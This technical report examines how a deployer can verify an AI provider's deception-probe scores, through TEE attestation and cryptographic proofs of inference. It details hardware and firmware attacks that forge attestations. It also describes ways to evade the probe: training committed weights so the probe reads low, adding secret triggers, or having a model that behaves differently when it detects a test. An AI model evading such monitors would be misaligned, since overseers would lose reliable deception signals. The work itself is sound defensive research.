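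A provider that did this could report any score it liked, and every item in the deployer's table of checks would still match. It would need to extract only one machine's key. The attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP, where Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned, and says that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers such attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

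*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, even cheaper physical attack, using a device built from $159 worth of parts. The device makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. An attacker needs physical access to the server once, to install the device, and can do everything else through software. On Intel TDX, the attacker can start its own malicious virtual machine and replace its launch measurement with that of a trusted program. A stronger memory-integrity setting protects other customers' virtual machines but doesn't prevent this forgery. A deployer therefore can't rely on that setting to stop a dishonest provider, which would be forging the measurement of its own virtual machine.

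### Attacks that need no physical access

AMD's attestation keys depend on the firmware version. Each chip repeatedly hashes a root secret, and older firmware receives a value further down the chain. Since nobody can reverse a hash, someone who breaks old firmware shouldn't be able to calculate the keys for newer versions. But Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. Anyone who has that secret can calculate the key for every version and sign reports that appear to come from the latest firmware.

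AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) says that the first part of the attack stopped working with firmware released in 2021. Shen and Qin quote AMD's reply that the root secret required no action because the attack depends on that older flaw. This may reassure owners who keep their own servers up to date, but a provider that owns the server could install the old firmware, extract the secret and then put the new firmware back. A deployer who relies on such a provider should therefore reject attestations from Milan processors (the EPYC 7003 series), whatever firmware they report.

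Two more attacks on AMD processors became public in November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Mior, in which an attacker who controls the server's startup software and hypervisor interferes with SEV-SNP as it starts. Researchers from ETH Zurich copied a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine, so that its attestations described the harmless program. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' page, calls the attack software-only, although the attack uses a device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has.

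The second attack, Skyfall, lets a hypervisor read data from inside a protected virtual machine, and has been used to recover a disk-encryption key. Reading data doesn't directly change a score, but if the program keeps a signing key in the virtual machine to save time, a provider that reads the key can sign whatever it wants.

| Attack | Hardware | What the provider would need | What it could do |
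|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Recent Intel Xeons, AMD Zen 5 | A device on the memory bus | Sign false Intel attestations, extract secrets on AMD |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | One brief visit to the server | Forge an Intel launch measurement, interfere with virtual machines on both |
| Milan key extraction | AMD EPYC 7003 | Control of the software and firmware | Sign attestations for any firmware version |
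| Mior | AMD Zen 5 (tested), perhaps Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Control of the startup software and hypervisor, and a device | Forge a launch measurement, read and change memory |
| Skyfall | AMD EPYC | Control of the hypervisor | Read secrets |

AMD does treat software attacks such as Mior and Skyfall as flaws to fix. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists firmware and processor updates dated 12 August, and planned to send server makers the remaining updates in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. The server's owner then has to install them, and a provider that wants to cheat has no reason to. The deployer should therefore reject attestations from earlier versions once the fixes are available. It should expect to do this again, because AMD has also published bulletins on *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* and *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, two other flaws that a malicious server operator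 might use to interfere with protected virtual machines.

The GPU adds code that outsiders can't easily examine. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, found that an H100 encrypted the contents of its commands but left some information about them readable and modifiable, which might let an attacker repeat, reorder or omit commands. The researchers didn't show that anyone could use this to change a model's output, and they couldn't assess the main path for computing tasks because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source. The GPU also depends on the virtual machine that controls it, so an attack on the CPU can undermine both.

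### Moving the machine out of the provider's hands

One way to address the physical objection is to run the system in somebody else's data centre. If the provider rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud company, the provider can't attach a device to the memory, and the cloud company controls the hypervisor. The provider would then need help from inside the cloud company to falsify scores with any of the attacks in the table. Renting a whole physical server is less safe, because the provider may then control the hypervisor.

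The deployer still has to know that the server is in that data centre, which an ordinary attestation doesn't show. A provider could rent a cloud server but run the service on a machine in its own office. Rezabek and colleagues propose ruling this out with evidence from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component in many servers that records what the machine loaded at startup. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the deployer compares its records with those in the Intel attestation. If they match, both should have come from the same machine in the cloud company's data centre.

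Rezabek and colleagues tested this on servers with Intel TDX in Google's cloud. Their design doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the necessary records of what a virtual machine loads after launch. They also assume that the cloud company won't attack its own hardware, because it would lose more by being caught than it could gain. That assumption is reasonable when the cloud company has no stake in the scores, but much weaker when Google serves Gemini from its own data centres, because the provider is then also the supposedly neutral party. De Meulemeester and colleagues also point out that a rogue technician could install a device, or someone could tamper with the hardware before delivery.

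A simpler version is a list of approved processors. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services, which had relied on TEEs run by strangers, are adding location checks or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. A deployer with one large provider could do the same. An auditor would visit the data centre, record the identity of each processor and seal the servers, since a device like DDRop takes only minutes to install. The deployer would then reject attestations from any other processor.

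Newer hardware may eventually help. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX and add quantum-resistant cryptography and trusted connections to devices. Neither feature addresses the weaknesses behind TEE.fail and DDRop, which lie in how processors encrypt memory and whether they can tell old data from new. A deployer should ask whether a new processor fixes both before treating it as safe in the provider's own building.

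Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several vendors, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. A deployer could also require a sample of scores to match between an Intel machine and an AMD machine, within the tolerance for rounding. The provider would then have to compromise both machines to falsify those scores. But the model's weights would sit on both, so an outsider who compromised either one could steal the weights.

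### Combining attestation with canaries and audits

Canaries and recomputed samples don't depend on the hardware's signature, so they can reveal a provider that has forged it, as long as the auditor recomputes the scores on a separate, trusted machine.

Attestation can also make canaries harder to recognise. If the deployer encrypts each request so that only the measured program can read it, the provider sees its size, its timing and the account that sent it, but not the text. A provider that broke the TEE could still read the text, so the deployer should disguise its canaries anyway.

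When an audit finds a wrong score, an attestation narrows down the possible causes. Without one, the provider can blame an old probe, an outdated chat template or a mix-up between requests. The attestation identifies the exact program, weights and probe, so the auditor can rerun them on the same input. If the rerun gives the same wrong score, the program has a bug. If it gives a different score, and rounding can't explain the difference, either the hardware malfunctioned or somebody forged the attestation, and the deployer should stop accepting scores from that machine.

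## Cryptographic proofs of inference

An attestation depends on secrets stored inside a chip, which the provider may be able to extract. A cryptographic proof relies on mathematics instead. The provider can run the model and probe on any machine, and attaches to the score a proof that it calculated the score correctly. The deployer can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the hardware. The main obstacle is that producing such a proof still takes tens of times as much computing as running the model.

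### The statement to prove

The provider first publishes two commitments, C_W to the model's weights and C_p to the probe. For each score, it then proves this statement:

> There are weights W matching C_W and a probe p matching C_p such that p, applied to the activations at layer L when W processes the text x, gives the score s.

The deployer knows C_W, C_p, L, x and s, while W and p stay secret. A valid proof supports all four claims that make that request's score genuine, as long as the commitments are to the agreed model and probe.

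The text x has to include the system prompt and any hidden reasoning. Otherwise the provider could pick a hidden prompt that lowers the score and still give a valid proof. The provider can keep this text secret by committing to it. *FlashProve-Next* puts the hidden prompts under the same published commitment as the weights, so the provider can't change them without publishing a new commitment.

For a deception score, the provider must also prove that W generated the reply. Even then, the provider could generate five replies and send the one with the lowest score, as it could with trusted hardware. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that prevents this by deriving the model's random choices from a number the client picks, so each request has only one correct reply.

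Yadav and colleagues list three properties that a zero-knowledge proof needs. Completeness means that an honest provider can always convince the deployer. Soundness means that a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement. Zero knowledge means that the deployer learns nothing except that the statement is true.

### Why checking can take less work than computing

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Freivalds' test checks a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]], and the provider claims that their product is C = [[19,22],[43,51]]. The last entry should be 50.

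The checker picks a random vector, here r = (1,2), and multiplies it by B, then by A:

B·r = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

A·(B·r) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

It also multiplies r by the claimed product:

C·r = (19 + 44, 43 + 102) = (63, 145)

If C were correct, the two results would match. They differ in the second entry, so the checker rejects the claim.

With r = (1,0) the test would have missed the error, because it would have multiplied the false entry by zero. If the checker picks each entry of r at random from q possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/q. Proof systems therefore use a very large q, which is about 2^124 in Solberg's.

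Freivalds' test saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4,000-by-4,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 billion multiplications. Checking the product with Freivalds' test takes 48 million, about 1,300 times fewer.

*Maverick* (2026) applies a similar test to language models whose matrix multiplications run on somebody else's server. The client multiplies each weight matrix by a secret vector in advance and keeps the results, which take up 3.3 gigabytes for Llama 4, compared with about 400 gigabytes for the weights. The server does no work beyond running the model. The client also receives the results of the server's multiplications, so it should be able to work out the activations and apply the probe itself. But someone with the true weights has to compute the stored results, so the method suits open models better than closed ones.

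### Sumcheck

A deployer of a closed model can't run Freivalds' test directly, because it doesn't have the weight matrices. Many proof systems use a related method called sumcheck, which verifies the sum of a large table of numbers by looking up a single value.

A table of four numbers, such as 3, 5, 2 and 4, can be written as a formula. Here, f(x,y) = 3 − x + 2y gives the four numbers, in order, at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The formula also has values at other points, such as (3,5), and the check depends on these values.

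1. The provider claims that the sum is 14. It adds up f over y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result as a formula in x: g(x) = 8 − 2x.
2. The deployer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 6 = 14. It then picks a random x, say 3, and calculates g(3) = 2.
3. The provider now has to show that f(3,0) + f(3,1) = 2. It sends k(y) = f(3,y) = 2y.
4. The deployer checks that k(0) + k(1) = 2, picks a random y, say 5, and calculates k(5) = 10.
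5. The deployer looks up f(3,5), which is 3 − 3 + 10 = 10. This matches, so it accepts the sum.

If the provider claims that the sum is 15, it has to send a false line in step 1, such as 9 − 3x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15. This line crosses the true one only at x = 1. The deployer picks 3 and gets 0 instead of 2, so the provider has to defend another false sum. If it sends 2y − 1 in step 3, the deployer calculates 9 at y = 5, but the lookup gives 10. The provider escapes detection only if the deployer picks a point where a false line crosses the true one. Checking a table of a million numbers takes only 20 rounds.

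Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, so sumcheck can reduce a claim about the product to a claim about one value from each of the two matrices. One is a weight matrix, and the provider proves its value using the commitment to the weights. The other is the previous layer's output, and the claim about its value becomes the next one to check. Solberg's system works backwards this way from the model's output to its input, which the deployer can compare with the text.

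Some steps are not sums of products, such as softmax, which turns attention scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For these steps, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table. Solberg counts about 700 billion of these table lookups for a 16,384-token text in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Keeping the weights secret

Anyone who sees the message 8 − 2x in the example learns that the first two numbers in the table add up to 8. To hide this, the provider can first commit to a second table of random numbers and state its sum. The deployer then picks a random multiplier, and they run sumcheck on the original table plus that multiple of the random one. The messages now look random, but a false sum still fails. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if somebody without the secret data could have produced messages that nobody can tell apart from the real ones.

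A provider with thousands of customers can't exchange messages with each of them for every score. It therefore generates the deployer's random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. This produces a single file that anyone can check later. But a dishonest provider can keep retrying until it gets random numbers that let a false score pass, so each attempt must have an extremely small chance of success.

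### What a probe would add

A linear probe on vectors of 8,192 entries takes 8,192 multiplications per token. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 70 billion, because it uses each weight roughly once per token. The probe therefore adds about one multiplication for every 8.5 million in the model.

Linear steps are also among the quickest to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured proofs for four models of between 1 and 2 billion parameters on 512 tokens. The complete proofs took 41 to 59 seconds, of which the linear layers took 4.1 to 6.0 seconds and softmax took 56% to 64%. A linear probe would be one more small linear step. The provider can leave out the sigmoid by proving w·h + b instead of the score. If the agreed rule is to take the highest token score, the provider only has to prove that the result equals one of the token scores and that none is higher.

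The proof can stop at the layer the probe reads, because later layers can't affect the activations there. For a probe at layer 40 of an 80-layer model, this roughly halves the work. *NANOZK* produces a separate proof for each layer, which should make stopping early straightforward. The saving disappears if the probe reads every layer, as Anthropic's does, or if the provider also has to prove that the model wrote the reply.

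These estimates come from arithmetic and proofs of other calculations. FlashProve, Sable and *FlashProve-Next*, the most recent systems described below, prove which tokens a model produced, but their proofs don't cover a probe's score.

### The nearest precedent: proofs of explanations

ExpProof, which Yadav and colleagues built to address the Bouncer Problem, comes closer. It proves that explanations were computed correctly using LIME, a common method for explaining a single decision. LIME creates random variations of the input, has the model classify them, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variations close to the original. The largest coefficients show which features mattered most.

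A dishonest owner could keep drawing new random variations until the explanation looked harmless. ExpProof prevents this by having the owner commit to a random number before the customer sends another. The sum of the two numbers determines the variations, so neither side can control them.

Fitting the formula is an optimisation problem, which would be slow to repeat inside a proof. Yadav and colleagues instead have the owner prove that the solution is good enough, using the duality gap, which limits how far it can be from the best one. Proving a probe score is simpler in this respect, because the probe's weights are fixed in advance and don't have to be fitted for each request.

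ExpProof also guarantees that the same committed model produces both the decision and the explanation. It does this for small neural networks and random forests, and its proofs for the networks are at most 13 kilobytes. A deception score needs an equivalent guarantee that the model that wrote the reply also supplied the activations. Language models are vastly larger than the models ExpProof handles, so it shows how to set up such a proof but gives little indication of the computing resources needed.

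### What proofs cost

In 2024, the system zkLLM proved the output of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead of such proofs at 1,000 times or more and describes full proofs for large models as still infeasible. Systems published in November 2026 have reduced the overhead to below 100 times.

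| System | Model | Proving time | Compared with running the model | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | Not measured on the same basis | About 200 KB | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens in batches | 71 to 94 times | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times | 135 MiB | No |
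| *FlashProve-Next* (2026) | Qwen3-0.6B | About 570 seconds for one reply | About 103 times | 8 MiB | Designed to |

Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect both a provider that substitutes another model and an attacker who tampers with the output. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Checking a proof takes 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor.

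FlashProve's overhead is measured against prefill, the single pass in which the model reads a text. This is the right comparison for a probe, because scoring an existing text needs only that pass. The speed of 110 tokens per second depends on proving 24 requests together. For a single request, *Maverick* reports that proving the next token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds. A proof would therefore arrive too late to help decide whether to block a reply, so the deployer would have to act on the score before checking it.

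Software bugs are another risk. Anthropic proved FlashProve's protocol correct in the proof checker Lean, but Pogorelec reports that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. For important disputes, a deployer should use the slower verifier written in Lean, because Lean guarantees that it accepts only statements covered by the formal proof.

Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, though it ran on a newer GPU. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system is meant for open models and for auditors.

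A provider could reduce the computing needed by committing to every score and proving only a random sample. In the earlier example, 920 checks among 100,000 requests gave a 99% chance of catching a provider that falsified 0.5% of its scores. If each proof takes 72 times as much computing as prefill, proving those 920 scores would take about two thirds as much computing as reading all 100,000 texts once. An auditor with the weights could recompute the same scores with about 1% as much computing as reading all the texts. Proofs therefore make most sense where a provider won't give any auditor access to its weights, or where one disputed score matters enough to justify the extra computing.

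### Proving an integer version of the model

FlashProve and Sable both prove a version of the model that uses only integers, because ordinary floating-point results change with the hardware and the batch. The proof is exact, so a provider can't hide small changes within a tolerance for rounding. But the integer model isn't quite the model most providers serve. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different most likely token from the original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's integer model picks a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of texts.

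The difference between the original model and its integer version matters less for scoring a fixed text than for writing one. If both versions read the same prompt, their activations should be similar, and the deployer could accept a small difference between the reported score and the proved one. The size of that difference would have to be measured, since neither system has been tried with a probe. If the original model wrote a reply, however, the integer version would have chosen some tokens differently, so the provider couldn't prove that the committed integer model wrote it. The simplest solution for a deception score is to serve the integer model and run the probe's acceptance test on it.

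### Sampled proofs and a single score

*FlashProve-Next* leaves the served model unchanged and proves only randomly chosen blocks of the computation. While the model runs, the server records the data that passes between blocks. The provider commits to these records after the reply is finished. A hash of the commitment determines which blocks are checked, and blocks that take more computing are more likely to be selected. For each selected block, the provider proves that the output follows from the input, allowing for rounding.

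If a share σ of the computation is bad, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − σ)^k

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, the provider's chance of success on each attempt is 2^−105. The chance must be this small because the provider can keep retrying. Even after 2^64 attempts, its overall chance of success is less than one in a trillion. The system takes 105 samples each from the computation for the input, the computation for the reply and the choice of tokens, for a total of 315 checks.

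The share σ is public, and anything below it can pass. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply without failing. Lowering σ makes the proof more expensive:

| Tolerated share of bad computation | Checks | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The default is reasonable for catching a provider that wants to save money. Switching to a smaller model or compressing all the weights makes almost every block wrong. Skipping a few blocks would save less, as would generating only some of the tokens with a cheaper model, which also requires keeping both models in memory.

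A provider can falsify a probe score with much smaller changes than that. Suppose a reply has 500 tokens, the model has 80 layers, and the provider falsifies the activations at one layer for one token. This affects about one part in 40,000 of the computation for the reply, so 105 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of including it. Each check also covers a few neighbouring steps, which might raise the chance to about 1%. Even the strictest setting in the table allows 4,000 times as much bad computation. If the provider changed only the probe's final multiplication, and sampling treated it like any other step, the checks would almost never find it. This conclusion is an inference from the published design, which doesn't cover probes.

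A designer could require the provider to prove the probe's arithmetic every time, as the system already does for some rules, such as whether a reply follows a required format. But the activations would still come from blocks that are only sampled. An activation at one token depends on all earlier tokens in all lower layers, so a firm guarantee about one score requires a proof of everything up to layer L.

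Version 1 also excludes content produced by other models, including external classifiers. The paper suggests covering these with separate commitments. That would work for a classifier that reads the visible text. But a probe reads activations from inside the main model, so the statement being proved would also have to link the probe's input to the main model's records.

Proving a reply is slow even with sampling. In the main test on Qwen3-0.6B, an outside source supplied the random numbers, which reduced the number of checks to 153. Generating a reply took 5.54 seconds, while proving it still took about 570 seconds. The paper therefore suggests proving at most 1% of replies. The number of checks doesn't grow with the model, so proving may take less time relative to generation for larger models, but the test of a complete 4-billion-parameter model used only a few checks.

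Anchuri and colleagues reduce proving time to milliseconds by giving up full proofs and zero knowledge. The provider commits to all the activations, and the verifier follows random paths backwards from the output to the input, checking one neuron in each layer. Checking neurons at random across the whole model didn't work well, because the differences between two models usually appeared only in late layers. For a probe in a middle layer, a better path would start at the probe's score, since a provider can falsify the score without changing the model's output. Anchuri and colleagues didn't test such a path, and it would still usually miss a change to a single activation because it checks only one neuron per layer.

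### A proof is relative to the commitment

A valid proof shows that the score follows from the committed weights, but not that these are the weights the provider advertised or that they belong to a good model. A provider that commits to the wrong model from the start can still produce valid proofs.

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, show that a provider can profit from this gap. The provider commits to weights that fit the architecture of a large model but need only as much computing as a much smaller one, then charges for the large model. Its proofs remain valid because the outputs do follow from the committed weights, but customers may wrongly take a valid proof as evidence of the model's size. Gong and colleagues note that tests of the deployed model's behaviour might still expose an exaggerated claim, although they didn't measure how well such tests work.

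Probe scores have a similar weakness, although this is an argument and not a result from the paper. A provider could train the weights so that the agreed probe gives low scores even when the model deceives, then commit to those weights. Every later proof would show that the provider ran the agreed probe on the right activations and reported the resulting score. The score would be genuine in every sense used here but would reveal nothing about deception. This can also happen by mistake, for instance if the provider commits to an updated model but keeps a probe trained on the old one.

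### Testing the committed model

The remedy is to run the acceptance test on the committed weights, with a proof for every test score. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built a general version, in which a provider proves that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated accuracy or fairness on a dataset. Anyone who later receives an output with a proof for the same commitment knows that the output came from the tested model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on an AI verification workshop, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. AI developers also have reason to want such proofs for themselves, since the proofs can reveal tampering by insiders.

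The provider should commit to the weights before an outside auditor builds the probe, so that it can't adjust the weights to suit that probe. The auditor then trains the probe on the committed model under supervision, the provider commits to the probe, and the sealed test follows. The provider might still prepare its weights against probes of the same general kind, and the test has to detect that.

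The price and computing time are manageable because the test happens only once per version. A test of 2,200 texts, as in the earlier example, would cost at most about $140 at Sable's price if each text had no more than 4,096 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, 2,200 texts of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 a little under six hours. Both estimates assume that the probe adds almost nothing to the price or computing time.

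If the provider has to prove every score under the same commitment, it can't use one model for tests and another for customers. The committed model could still behave differently in tests, either because the provider trained it to respond to a secret trigger or because it detects that it is being tested. The test set should closely resemble real traffic. The deployer should also keep sending new positive canaries after the test, because a proof doesn't establish whether the probe still works on inputs that nobody has labelled.
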